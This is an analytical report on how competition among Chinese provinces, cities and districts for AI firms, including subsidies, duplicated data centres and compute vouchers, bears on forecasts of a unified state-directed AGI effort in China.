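# Local government competition and duplicative investment in Chinese AI policy

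## China's levels of government and the forecast of a unified AGI effort

Local governments in China compete for artificial intelligence (AI) companies. Provinces, cities and city districts pay firms to move in, refund part of their computing bills, buy shares in them through public investment funds and build data centres for them. Many places want the same firms, so their offers tend to be similar. The national government sets the country's AI goals but leaves much of the spending and detail to lower levels of government.

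Some forecasters expect that before the end of the decade, China will put its best researchers and most of its advanced chips into a single state-directed project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Competition between local governments looks like an obstacle to such a project. How big an obstacle depends on who in China decides, pays and builds, and on exactly what the forecasters claim.

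Compute is the computing capacity that companies use to train and run AI models. Private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent own much of China's compute, but state-owned enterprises (companies that the central government or a local one owns or controls) also build and run data centres. Chinese officials use the word involution, *neijuan*, for price wars and subsidy races in which everyone spends more and no one gains. Duplicative investment, which China's leader Xi Jinping criticised in 2025, means that several localities pay for more similar facilities or firms than total demand can support. The two problems often occur together, but either can occur alone. If two cities keep outbidding each other for one startup, they are in an involutionary race even though only one office gets built. Cities can also duplicate investment without knowing of each other's plans, for example when two of them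 each build a data centre that sits half empty.

### Who decides and who pays

Four levels of government matter for AI. At the top, the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) sets priorities, and the State Council, China's cabinet, issues plans. The main central agencies are the economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC); the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT); the Ministry of Science and Technology; and the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

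Mainland China has 31 provincial governments below the central government. Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin and Chongqing are cities that rank as provinces, so "Beijing" can mean the national government or the city government. Provinces are divided into several hundred cities and other prefectures, which are divided into thousands of districts and counties. Governments at even the lowest of these levels now make AI policy. In December 2025 Haizhu, a district of the southern city of Guangzhou, opened an AI development bureau, which the state news agency Xinhua (2025) described as the first independent one at district level. Part of the bureau's job is to deal with fragmented management and scattered resources.

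State Council plans usually set a general direction and leave central departments and local governments to work out the concrete steps, according to *AI Politics Is Local* from DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. *Innovation Ecosystems Theory Revisited* (Arenal, Armuña and colleagues, 2025) describes much the same arrangement, in which the central government controls the overall setting while regional, city and district governments run their own policy experiments, which can be dropped or extended depending on results. Its fieldwork dates from 2017 and 2018 and drew only 26 survey responses, so it is best read as a rough account of the early years.

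Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Oxford, found that provincial and local governments' share of China's public spending on science and technology rose from 48 per cent in 2007–2011 to 59 per cent in 2015–2016. These figures are old and cover far more than AI, but they show that the central government was spending less than provincial and local governments when the AI boom began. Higher levels of government still appoint and promote the officials below them, and local budgets depend on local firms, so a mayor has both career and tax reasons to want an AI industry.

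National and city governments can also back the same AGI institute. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, for example, opened in 2020 with support from both the city government and the science ministry (Johnson 2025, *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*).

### From one national plan to dozens of local ones

In July 2017 the State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set targets in three steps (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). By 2020 China was to keep pace with the world's advanced level and have a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan. By 2025 some of its technologies were to lead the world and the core industry was to exceed 400 billion yuan. By 2030 China was to be the world's primary AI innovation centre, with a core industry worth more than one trillion yuan.

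In the plan, the State Council called for companies to choose the technology and for the market to dominate the allocation of resources. It also wanted to use the socialist system's ability to "concentrate forces to do major undertakings", the traditional phrase for a big national project. These principles can conflict, and officials could find support in the plan for either one. The State Council also called for trials in all localities and asked officials to spread whatever methods proved replicable, so it intended some copying.

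The now-closed research group MacroPolo interpreted the 2030 goal as a signal to mayors, university presidents and provincial transport chiefs that they would be rewarded for promoting AI. They responded by buying AI products, subsidising AI companies and adapting infrastructure. Their projects concentrated on applications and mostly did not involve fundamental research. This matters for AGI forecasts because a city can carry out AI policy, for example by buying facial recognition cameras, without competing to build a frontier model.

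By mid-April 2018, nine months after the national plan, 18 provinces and municipalities had drawn up their own AI plans, according to Stiftung Mercator's *MERICS Economic Indicators*. Ding found that by the end of that year, more than 20 provinces had issued at least 30 AI policies. Ding added up the targets in the local plans that gave figures and got a core AI industry of 429 billion yuan by 2020, nearly three times the national target for the same year. The boundary of "core AI" is unclear, and Ding treats the sum as a measure of ambition rather than a forecast of output. Still, the sum shows duplication, because each place planned for a share of the national industry and the shares added up to far more than the national target.

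Some localities, including Hangzhou and Hefei, had AI policies before the national plan appeared. Zeng (2020) argues that the national plan was an upgrade of existing local initiatives, and that domestic players competing for resources, with economic motives, drove it more than any geopolitical design did.

The science ministry then began to designate national AI pilot zones. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, there were 11 by January 2020, in cities where the industry was already established. By December 2021 there were 17, and Xinhua (2021) reported that the zones relied on local governments to carry out demonstrations and policy trials.

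*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, divides the years since the plan into four periods. In the "Go-Go Era", from 2017 to early 2020, there were few rules, and provinces and cities built research parks and handed out subsidies in the hope of becoming national AI hubs. Chinese governments set up an average of 238 venture capital funds a year between 2013 and 2018, and the plan turned this existing system towards AI. The funds also reached inland areas where private investors seldom went.

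The "Crackdown Era" followed, from 2020 to late 2022. The economy was strong, leaders believed that Chinese AI had largely caught up with American AI, and the CAC took the lead with rules on algorithms and synthetic media. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 ended that confidence. In the "Catch-Up Era", which lasted until early 2025, regulators softened their draft rules on generative AI and the NDRC gained influence. By then, many local governments were so deeply in debt that they could not pay salaries.

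The current "Crossroads Era" began when the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1, a model that put Chinese developers back at the frontier. Singer and Sheehan argue that, for the first time since 2017, technological confidence is high while the economy is weak. The national slogan is now "AI+", meaning the spread of AI through ordinary industries. They compare it to a meme because everyone can see from it what the leadership wants, but no ministry gets specific instructions. In response, the north-eastern province of Liaoning set a goal of 100 billion yuan in AI industry by 2027, built around its two main cities. State-owned enterprises and local governments, many of them in debt, have rushed to install DeepSeek's models, much as they rushed to buy AI products after 2017.

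A year later, the pattern had spread to the provinces' own five-year plans. People's Daily's *China's 31 Provinces to Advance Differentiated AI Development* (2026) reviewed the provincial outlines and found that 23 provinces want to strengthen or optimise computing infrastructure, 17 are focusing on models and algorithms, and nine support general-purpose large models. The newspaper presents this as healthy specialisation, but these counts cannot show whether the plans complement or repeat one another. In the same article, an NDRC official warned the regions against "disorderly competition and blind expansion".

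The centre has also been tightening its control. In March 2023 it set up a Central Science and Technology Commission to make the main decisions on science and technology, which the science ministry carries out. IGCC and MERICS's *(Re)Centralization* (2024) describes this as a big change after four decades in which local governments had wide freedom in economic policy. Johnson sees AGI as a top-priority project within an increasingly centralised planning apparatus. Zeng's account is nearly the opposite, but it dates from five years earlier, before the commission existed, and a system can develop from the bottom up and later come under tighter control.

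### What AI 2027 predicts for China

The best-known version of the forecast is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. It presents their best guess at how AI might develop as a month-by-month story, though they are quite uncertain about it.

In the scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026. Its leading AI company is DeepCent, a fictional firm named to avoid singling out DeepSeek, Alibaba or Tencent, and its models are about six months behind the best American ones. China's leader, until then suspicious of software companies, commits to a big push on AI and starts nationalising Chinese AI research.

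At first the companies share only ideas while they finish their current work. By the end of 2026 they share model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and divide tasks among one another's data centres. Over a year, the best researchers merge into a collective that DeepCent leads. Meanwhile the state creates a "Centralized Development Zone" at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a giant data centre and secure offices and housing where the researchers will eventually move.

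| Date in the scenario | China's AI compute working for the collective | The Tianwan site |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | Almost 50% | Receives over 80% of new chips |
| End of 2026 | No figure | Receives over 90% of new chips |
| February 2027 | No figure | Holds 40% of China's AI compute |
| August 2027 | Almost all | Holds more than half of the collective's compute |

The full forecast puts the share of new chips going to the site at over 80%, while its shorter summary says all of them. The notes to the full text give reasons for the lower figure that bear directly on local competition. Some companies had already secured large orders and do not want to give everything to the national effort. Existing chips are busy with work such as social network recommendations, and many are in small clusters too far apart to be useful. The forecast therefore already allows for scattered compute, but it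 predicts that the scatter will stop mattering within about a year. By August 2027, it expects only chips at sites without hardened security to remain outside the project.

*Why America Wins*, a companion post from the same group, AI Futures Project, gives its figures as shares of global compute. China holds 15% and pools 10% in one national effort. The post argues that America would keep a modest lead, and it counts near-total Chinese centralisation among its "conservative assumptions", meaning ones generous to China. AI Futures Project may therefore have set the degree of pooling high for the sake of that argument, so it is hard to tell how likely the group thought it.

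The projected dates have also moved later. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, from February 2026, estimated that progress was roughly 58 to 66% of the scenario's pace, and one of its adjusted projections put the jump to superintelligence between mid-2028 and mid-2030. A merger two years late would still be broadly consistent with the forecast, though not with its original dates.

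Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, had made a looser prediction in a 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner wrote that if the CCP "wakes up to AGI", it should be expected to make "extraordinary efforts" to compete, and that America should plan for "a full-throated Chinese AGI effort". China would compete by building more power and data centres than the United States and by stealing American algorithms. The merger the series describes is American, although people sometimes cite it as a forecast that Chinese companies would merge. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, the leading Western labs combine more or less voluntarily, the US Congress provides trillions of dollars, and a core team of a few hundred researchers is working at a secure location by 2027 or 2028. For China, the series describes only "a formidable AGI effort", which a government could mount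 while several companies were still competing.

### What a unified effort would need

The state does not own China's most important AI companies. In a unified AGI effort, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek would have to give their rivals their algorithms, data and model weights. Beijing can discipline private firms, but making competitors work well together is harder. During the Crackdown Era, according to the Carnegie Endowment paper, regulators halted the share listing of the finance company Ant Group at the last minute and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, and state bodies took board seats at some technology companies. In *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, Cheng and Lim (2025) argue that central and local governments have taken a subtle and collaborative approach to AI firms, rather than the top-down command commonly assumed.

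A unified effort also requires control of the chips. Steering new ones to a single site means overriding the orders of companies and of any local government that wants its own data centre. Pooling chips already installed is technically as well as politically difficult, since different makes are not always easy to link, as *AI 2027* acknowledges. The site also needs power, so *AI 2027* places it next to a nuclear plant. *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, in American Affairs, says that a country must also coordinate data on a huge scale to compete at the frontier.

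Researchers would have to leave their employers, and often the cities that had courted those employers, for a guarded compound. DeepSeek is a partial precedent. According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, some of its staff have reportedly surrendered their passports, and authorities in Zhejiang, its home province, reportedly screen its investors and have told headhunters not to recruit its staff. But these measures are meant to keep people where they are. With the investors and headhunters, the provincial government was protecting a local company, and a national project would need that government to let the same people go.

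In AI 2027, the Tianwan site reaches the equivalent of two million Nvidia H100 chips by February 2027. It would cost about $80 billion at the same rate as the scenario's American data centre network, which has cost $100 billion for the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s. China's less efficient chips could add to that cost. The central government could fund the site through its budget or the state banks. Or it could take over money that provinces and cities now spend on AI, but it would then be asking them to give up industries they have spent years trying to attract.

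Beijing could pursue a unified AGI effort while local competition continues. It could leave industrial parks, subsidies and smaller data centres to the provinces and still gather a few companies and the best chips in one place. The question is whether local governments control enough of the firms, chips, researchers and money to stop or seriously delay such a project in the late 2020s, or are competing mostly over things the project could do without.

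## Theories of why local governments copy one another

Scholars were trying to explain duplicated investment in China long before the country had an AI industry. They disagree about what local officials want and how much control Beijing has over them, so they also disagree about what would stop the copying.

### The promotion tournament

The best-known explanation is that officials copy one another because they are competing for the same promotions. Zhou Li-an argued in *A Study of the Promotion Tournament among Chinese Local Officials* (2007) that each level of government in China runs a contest among the heads of the governments below it. The higher government chooses a measure and promotes whoever does best on it. From the 1980s, the usual measure was growth in gross domestic product (GDP).

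Zhou lists five conditions for a promotion contest. The higher government must control appointments, and both it and the competing officials must be able to observe the measure used to judge them. Each official's results must be separable from the others', officials must be able to influence their own results, and they must find it hard to collude. Zhou thinks China meets all five. Provinces do similar work and are easy to compare, and local governments control land, permits and loan guarantees. Officials are unlikely to collude because anyone who misses promotion at one level cannot enter the contest at the next, and age limits leave little time to try again.

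Each level of government passes the pressure down to the next. For 2006–2010, the national growth target was 7.5 per cent a year, but the provinces' targets averaged 10.1 per cent and the lowest was 8.5 per cent. The early provincial AI targets, which added up to nearly three times the national one, seem to follow the same pattern.

A contest over growth does not by itself explain why cities choose the same industry. Zhou attributes this partly to promotion being zero-sum. A rival's success lowers an official's own chances, so it can make sense to fight over a firm even at a financial loss. Zhou (2022), in the review *Promotion Tournaments*, also describes a model by Liu Ruiming in which officials who have poor information and dislike risk imitate their rivals. Copying protects them because if the industry fails, it fails for everyone and the ranking hardly changes.

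Rivalry can also discourage cities from using one another's firms. *Tournament-Style Political Competition and Local Protectionism*, by Fang, Li and Wu, presents a model in which officials steer resources away from companies in competing cities, even when this is inefficient. For AI, that would mean a city building its own data centre when it could rent capacity from a rival.

If Zhou is right, local governments will tend to spend AI subsidies on things their superiors can count or see. The review reports a study by Wu Min and Zhou in which city spending on roads, parks and other visible works rose until a leader's third year in office, then fell. Spending on drains showed no such pattern. A new data centre, like a park, is easier to show a visitor than slow research with an uncertain result. Zhou's theory also implies that cities will match the offers of rivals of the same rank, and sometimes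 pay more for a firm than it is worth to them.

### Two cities and one firm

Suppose an AI company will open its headquarters in one of two cities. The headquarters is worth 100 million yuan to the city that gets it. Each city decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to offer a 40 million yuan subsidy, payable only if the company comes. If the offers are equal, the company is equally likely to pick either city. The table shows what each city can expect, in millions of yuan.

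| | City B offers nothing | City B offers 40 |
|---|---|---|
| City A offers nothing | A: 50, B: 50 | A: 0, B: 60 |
| City A offers 40 | A: 60, B: 0 | A: 30, B: 30 |

A does better by subsidising, whatever B does. Subsidising raises the amount A expects from 50 million to 60 million if B offers nothing, and from zero to 30 million if B subsidises. B faces the same choice, so both subsidise and each expects 30 million, although each would have expected 50 million if neither had subsidised. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

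The cities' combined loss of 40 million yuan goes to the company, which may spend it well. This race is involutionary, but it involves no duplicative investment. Suppose instead that each city must build a 40 million yuan data centre before the company chooses. If both build, each has an even chance of gaining 100 million but must spend 40 million either way, so its expected gain is 10 million. Because a city that stays out gets nothing, both build, and one data centre is left without a tenant.

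Adding a third city to the subsidy race makes it harder for each city to abstain. If all three abstain, each expects 33 million, but a city that subsidises alone still expects 60 million. The gain from subsidising alone therefore rises from 10 million with two cities to about 27 million with three. If all three subsidise, each expects 20 million.

In the building race, by contrast, a third city that cared only about money would stay out once the other two had committed. A one-in-three chance of 100 million yuan is worth 33 million, less than the data centre costs. But suppose each mayor also hopes that landing the company will lead to promotion, and values that chance as much as another 30 million yuan for the city. A one-in-three chance of 130 million is worth 43 million, so the third mayor builds too. The three cities then spend 120 million yuan to win something worth 100 million.

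Beijing could cap the subsidy at 10 million. With two cities, both would still offer the maximum, but each would expect 45 million instead of 30 million. A ban on subsidies could get them back to 50 million if the penalty were large enough. If Beijing fined any city 20 million for making an offer, each city would do what it expected its rival to do. When the rival obeys, obeying brings 50 million and cheating brings 40 million. When the rival cheats, obeying brings nothing and cheating brings 10 million. Only a fine above 30 million makes obeying the better choice whatever the rival does.

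Zhou's 2007 article describes the same problem in Beijing's past campaigns against overinvestment. Each region hoped the others would cut back so that its own extra investment would put it ahead, and Beijing seldom punished the offenders. A real cap is also easier to evade than the one in this example, since a city can replace cash with cheap land or buy shares in the company.

### Central control of careers, local control of the economy

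In *The Fundamental Institutions of China's Reforms and Development*, Xu Chenggang (2011) treats the promotion contest as part of a wider system he calls regionally decentralised authoritarianism. Beijing decides who gets the top jobs, while provinces, cities and counties run most of the economy. In the early 2000s these lower governments did about 70 per cent of China's public spending, compared with 46 per cent in the United States and 40 per cent in Germany, both federations.

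Chinese regions are also unusually self-contained. The Soviet Union organised its economy through specialised ministries, but Mao's campaigns left China with hundreds of small regional economies. When the market reforms began in the late 1970s, 300 counties had steel plants and more than 20 provinces had state firms that made cars or tractors. Xu argues that the similarity between regional economies makes regions easy to rank against one another. It also helps explain why a new industry can appear in many regions at once.

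Where Beijing has no explicit policy, local governments decide by default, though Beijing can always step in. It enforces obedience on the issues it cares about most, such as political unity and economic stability, but on many others its control over officials' careers has often failed to make them comply. This suggests that each province will want its own AI parks, funds and data centres for as long as Beijing treats AI as ordinary industrial policy. If the leadership came to see AI as vital to national survival, the provinces could comply quickly.

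*The Post-Mao Reform and Its Cessation* (Xu 2025) describes the system's rise and fall and a return to rigid central control. Even Xu's earlier work treated regional competition as a temporary way to motivate officials, according to a profile by the Institute for New Economic Thinking. Evidence from the 1990s and 2000s may therefore overstate how freely provinces can act now.

### Tax shares and land

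Another group of economists, including Qian Yingyi and Barry Weingast, attributed local governments' enthusiasm for business to public revenue rather than officials' careers. Under the budget contracts of the 1980s, localities kept a share of the taxes they raised, so they gained when local firms grew.

According to Xu's 2011 article, a tax reform in 1994 cut the share of government revenue going to lower levels of government from 78 per cent in 1993 to 44 per cent in 1994, while their share of spending stayed near 70 per cent. They made up for the loss with income from outside the regular budget and gained more control over land.

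Ling Chen, in *China's Economic Involution*, estimates that property once supplied about 40 per cent of local revenue. The housing slump cut that income and left localities with huge debts, so they turned to manufacturing and to industries that Beijing favours. Chen finds the heaviest subsidies in a few of these industries, including AI, electric vehicles and wind power, where the same projects appear in one locality after another. Chen also points to the growth targets that Beijing sets and uses to judge local governments.

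Local governments cannot set their own tax rates, so a city that wants to undercut its neighbour has to use cash, cheap land or refunds such as compute vouchers. If revenue is the motive, cities would be expected to require subsidised AI firms to register, invest and pay tax locally. The effect of falling land income on the size of the subsidies is less clear, because a poorer city needs new taxpayers more but has less money to attract them.

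Zhou has two objections to the fiscal account. Public revenue does not belong to the mayor, so it is not obvious why a mayor would try to maximise it. And local governments remained just as keen on growth after 1994, when Beijing took a much larger share of the proceeds.

### Fragmented authoritarianism

In *Policy Making in China* (1988), the American political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg studied how Chinese officials made energy decisions in the 1980s. They argued that authority below the top leaders was split among many ministries and regions. A ministry and a province held the same rank, so neither could give the other a binding order. Officials had to bargain, and a project went ahead once enough agencies had a reason to support it. This model became known as fragmented authoritarianism.

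In one theory, central ministries can cause duplication even if mayors don't compete with one another. The economic planning agency, the industry ministry and the science ministry may each want their own AI programme, with local partners they can present as results. A city can then collect a title and some money from each. One ministry may still be paying for data centres while another tries to stop their construction. If this theory is right, subsidies should overlap within a single city as well as between cities.

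Zhou's 2022 review describes a similar pattern far below the ministries, found in a study by Huang Xiaochun and Zhou of how cities reform neighbourhood services. Specialist departments teamed up with the neighbourhood governments they dealt with, and the pairs competed to impress their superiors. The study shows how departments and local governments can sponsor each other's showcase projects, though it was not about AI.

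### Copying as experiment

Yuen Yuen Ang, another political scientist, takes a much more favourable view of local initiative. In *How China Escaped the Poverty Trap* (2016), Ang argues that China developed through "directed improvisation". Central leaders set the goals and limits, sometimes keeping instructions deliberately vague, and local officials improvised with whatever they had. Beijing could not know in advance what would work in places as different as a coastal port and an inland farming county. By this reasoning, each local AI plan is a trial, and good results spread when other governments copy them.

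China's market reforms strongly support this view. In the late 1970s, according to Xu's 2011 article, the leaders of Sichuan and Anhui let a few places try farming arrangements that national policy did not yet allow. Beijing later extended the reform nationwide, and both leaders rose to the top of the national government. Local trials also lowered the political risk of reform, because supporters could point to results. Zhou adds that local innovators could expect a reward if they succeeded and little punishment if they failed, so career ambition can drive useful experiments as well as wasteful competition.

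Hongbin Cai and Daniel Treisman have questioned how much local policy experimentation depends on decentralisation. According to Zhou's 2007 article, they argue that centralised states can also run local trials, and that someone at the centre has to design the trials and spread the results. By that argument, more central control over AI would not necessarily reduce experimentation.

Whether copying helps depends on what cities copy, when they copy it and how easily they can reverse it. If one city finds a quicker way to license driverless taxis, 30 others can adopt it and all benefit. If 30 cities plan to host the country's leading AI company, at most one can succeed. A city that waits for its neighbour's results can learn from them, but cities that all launch the same scheme in the same year have little to learn from until they have spent the money. Mistakes are also easier to correct in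 a voucher programme, which a city can let lapse after a year, than in a data centre, where the city cannot recover what it spent.

In *"Bureaucracy + Markets" and China's Growth Story*, Zhou (2018) sets out three conditions for government and business to work well together. Officials need a political reason to act, markets have to limit the damage officials can do, and information about results has to reach them. The Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign of the late 1950s, shows what can happen when only the first condition holds. Regions competed to exceed production targets after the state had closed down markets, and in Xu's account the campaign became a contest of exaggeration and lies that ended in famine. AI subsidies are far less extreme, but a data centre whose builder and main customer are the same local government faces only a weak market test.

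Yang Peihong's *A Political-Economy Analysis of Duplicative Construction* uses a model of government-led investment to show that places can duplicate projects even while total investment is too low. China could therefore have too many small data centres and too little of the advanced compute that frontier models need, so half-empty data centres would not prove that the country had spent too much on compute overall.

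### Does growth win promotion?

Zhou's theory has had more statistical testing than the others, and the early results supported it. In *Political Turnover and Economic Performance* (2005), Li Hongbin and Zhou found that between 1979 and 1995, top provincial leaders whose provinces performed better economically were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their jobs. Qiao Kunyuan, in *The Promotion Tournament for Chinese Officials* (2013), compared measures that superiors might use to judge officials and found that only economic growth qualified. In *Official Promotion and Economic and Social Development* (2020), a review of the research, Zeng Xiangquan, Li and Wang found that most studies supported the theory.

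Other researchers found no such effect. Lian Hong's *Incentive Design, Interaction between Levels and Government-Business Relations* (2013) cites two of these studies. Sonja Opper and Stefan Brehm found that personal networks clearly affected promotion, while the effect of economic performance was unclear. Tao Ran and colleagues re-examined the provincial evidence and found no significant effect of economic performance.

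In a 2022 review, Zhou replies that Tao's team used different data and a different definition of promotion. For example, they counted a provincial governor's move to vice-minister as a sideways step. They also measured growth against a more complicated benchmark, and Zhou sees no reason to think that officials' superiors actually use it. These objections are fair, but neither side's finding is very secure when it depends on how researchers classify a few job moves.

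The evidence that economic performance affects officials' promotions may be stronger for lower levels of government, which matters because cities and districts hand out many of the AI subsidies. Pierre Landry and colleagues, whom Zhou cites, found that relative economic performance affected promotions more at the city and county levels than at the provincial level.

The evidence that growth wins promotion also depends on the years studied. *Is Promotion through Performance Sustainable?* (Mei Ciqi and Zhai Xiaozhen, 2018) covers the mayors of 16 major cities from 1982 to 2011. Over the whole period, mayors with better economic results were more likely to be promoted. When the period is split into decades, however, the link is significant only in the middle decade and slightly negative in the last. In 2013 the Communist Party told its organisations to stop ranking local officials by GDP. The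 AI boom has therefore come when the theory that growth wins promotion has the least support.

Zhou answers that the contest continues with different measures, such as clean air or innovation. That may well be true, but it makes the theory harder to test. If almost any measure can count, researchers need to know which AI results superiors reward before they can tell whether officials are competing over them.

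Zuo Cai's *How Incentives for Local Leading Officials Work* examined more than 600 local rules for evaluating officials and found no strong link between meeting targets and winning promotion. Superiors used the targets mainly to tell officials what they wanted. This suggests that if every city gets the same message about AI, many will launch similar projects even if nobody is competing for a promotion.

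### What theory cannot settle

Career and revenue motives often lead to the same behaviour, so Zhou proposes separating them by looking at individual leaders. If revenue is the motive, behaviour should not depend on a mayor's age, years in office, or the city's rank among its rivals. One study in the review found that investment moved together more closely between cities of similar economic size in the same province than between neighbouring cities, which fits a contest for promotion. But superiors also judge officials on tax revenue, so a mayor may pursue revenue to win promotion.

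Under the promotion theory, cautious officials copy their rivals, but Zhou also expects officials in places that have fallen far behind to take risks on projects that may fail. A city that copies its neighbour's AI plan and a city that tries something no other city has tried could therefore both count as evidence for the theory.

A model also cannot show how much money China is wasting. The result of the two-city example depends on the company's value and the subsidy's cost, and the example assumes that the company would have opened somewhere anyway. If a subsidy led to a useful company that would not otherwise exist, the country as a whole could gain. Determining whether it does requires evidence about what subsidised firms go on to do.

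The theories also imply different ways for Beijing to gather scattered compute into one project. If mayors mainly want promotion, Beijing could reward them for giving up chips. If they need revenue, Beijing would have to replace the income they expected from their data centres. If rival ministries cause the duplication, Beijing would need a body with authority over the ministries and the provinces.

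## Compute vouchers: the published rules and what reporters found

A compute voucher, or *suanli quan*, covers part of what a company spends on renting computing capacity. Chengdu, in south-western China, began a pilot in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies*. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas* reports that after a meeting that December, the NDRC added vouchers to its guidance for Eastern Data, Western Compute, the national programme to build computing hubs in the west. Many cities and several provinces now offer them.

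The published terms offer a test of both the rivalry and the revenue explanations of local competition, and there is some evidence for each.

### How a voucher works

Shenzhen's scheme is the closest to a literal voucher. The city's science and technology innovation bureau issues "training vouchers" to companies, universities and research institutes that rent compute to train or run large AI models.

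The bureau accepts these vouchers only from compute providers on its list. Its 2025 guide for providers requires them to be legally based in Shenzhen or have a branch there, hold a telecoms licence and keep usage logs. They must also offer at least 300 PFLOPS of AI compute, roughly what 300 Nvidia H100 chips can do.

A customer signs a contract with a listed provider and applies to the bureau for a voucher. According to the bureau's 2025 guide for applicants, the customer must be spending at least 500,000 yuan a year. The voucher covers up to 50 per cent of the contract, or 60 per cent if the company is less than a year old. No customer can get more than 10 million yuan a year, and vouchers left over from the previous year count towards that limit.

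After the provider delivers the compute, the customer pays part of the bill in money and the rest with the voucher. The provider then claims the voucher's value from the city. According to the bureau's 2026 redemption guide, the provider must submit invoices, bank records and evidence of what the training produced, and a decision can take 60 working days.

In Shanghai, companies usually pay their whole compute bill and claim part of it back. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (2026) planned four rounds of claims for 2026, the first in May. Claims can include rent for AI chips but not storage, networking or security. The company's district government checks the documents and passes them to the city. Compute providers can also file claims for their customers through a city platform, and operators of "AI towns", the city's subsidised clusters of AI firms, can do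 so for their tenants.

In Shanghai, an outside auditor checks these claims against the company's accounts, contracts and bank records. The company must also submit electronic logs of its training jobs, showing the chip model, the number of chips, and the start and end times to the second. In the commission's sample form, a company rents 128 chips for 90 days, or 11,520 "card-days", and uses 10,190 card-days, about 88 per cent.

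Most cities also refuse to pay when the customer and the provider are related companies. Suppose a company rents compute worth 6 million yuan and the city pays half. If the provider invoices honestly, the company pays 3 million. If the provider instead invoices 10 million and secretly hands back 4 million, the city pays 5 million and the company only 1 million. Beijing's city government tries to prevent this by requiring both market-level prices and unrelated suppliers.

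Some voucher conditions are weak evidence that cities subsidise firms to gain taxpayers, because any city that wanted to keep out shell companies would set similar ones. Applicants in Shanghai must state on the form whether each core member of the research team pays tax in the city. Applicants to the Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area (E-Town) must operate within its 225 square kilometres and have fixed premises there, according to the zone's voucher guide for the first half of 2026.

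Shenzhen's list of approved providers is stronger evidence of local protection. A Shenzhen start-up that finds cheaper compute elsewhere can't use its voucher there unless the seller has a branch in the city and is on the list. Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang province, similarly pays only for compute from centres that fit its own plan or from partners in its matching scheme. If many cities do this, vouchers keep demand with locally approved suppliers, while the national programme tries to send it to wherever compute is cheapest.

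### What the cities offer

The table gives the main terms in six cities. All the rates are maximums. The north-eastern city is a provincial capital that the magazine *Outlook Weekly* described but did not name.

| City | Budget for compute vouchers | Share of the bill | Limit per firm | Preference for Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | 600 million yuan | 30% from the city; up to 100% with district money, for at most a year | None stated | None in the voucher rate |
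| Beijing | No total given | 10% to 50%, in four tiers | 300,000 to 30 million yuan | Excludes hardware that national authorities call unsafe or advise against |
| Shenzhen | 500 million yuan | 50%, or 60% for new firms | 10 million yuan | None stated |
| Hangzhou | 250 million yuan a year | 30% | 8 million yuan | 20% for most users of other chips |
| Hohhot | 50 million yuan a year | Not given | Not given | Not given |
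| North-eastern capital | Not reported | Not reported | 1 million yuan | Not reported |

News reports and even official English pages often get these terms wrong. Tom's Hardware gives Shanghai's rate as 80 per cent, but under Shanghai's *Several Measures to Further Expand the Application of AI* (2025), the city pays up to 30 per cent. The measures also let the city and district together pay up to 100 per cent for a year under a policy to help young and small firms. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025) also gives the 30 per cent figure.

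Reports also differ on the size of Shanghai's budget. GMT8 Press' *Every year, Shanghai allocates 1 billion RMB worth of computing power vouchers* (2026) gives a figure of one billion yuan a year. That is probably the sum of three programmes in the 2025 measures: 600 million for compute, 300 million for AI models and 100 million for training data.

The two English announcements of Hangzhou's plan give voucher totals that differ by a factor of ten. The Hangzhou Municipal Government's *Hangzhou unveils 20 new AI policies to build national innovation hub* (2025) puts the four-year programme at 10 billion yuan, while *Hangzhou rolls out 20 new policies to build artificial intelligence hub* (2025) puts it at one billion. Hangzhou's *Several Measures to Support the High-Quality Development of the Whole AI Industry Chain* (2024) confirms the lower figure. It provides 250 million yuan a year and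 is valid until the end of 2027, which makes one billion over four calendar years.

Both announcements also mention combined subsidies of up to 60 per cent, although the 2024 measures allow no more than 30 per cent and bar firms from collecting twice under overlapping policies within the city. Provincial or national money might make up the difference, but neither announcement gives a breakdown.

Beijing's city government varies its offer more than the others do. Its *Compute Voucher Application Instructions* (2026) give the best terms to "new-type" research institutes, which are flexible laboratories that often have government backing. Those working on subjects such as AI agents or robotics can recover half their compute bill, up to 30 million yuan. Companies with compute contracts of at least 20 million yuan and a project that officials favour can get 20 per cent back, up to 5 million. Open-source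 projects can get up to 1 million yuan, and firms with a newly filed or registered model up to 300,000. An applicant can use only one of the four tiers.

Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, offers vouchers for a different reason, as it is one of the western computing hubs and sells capacity to eastern customers. Lian Peng (2026) reports in *From China's Cloud Valley to the World's Compute Valley* that the city sets aside 128 million yuan a year for compute and AI, including 50 million for vouchers. Its voucher budget is less than a tenth of Shanghai's, but Hohhot also offers cheap power.

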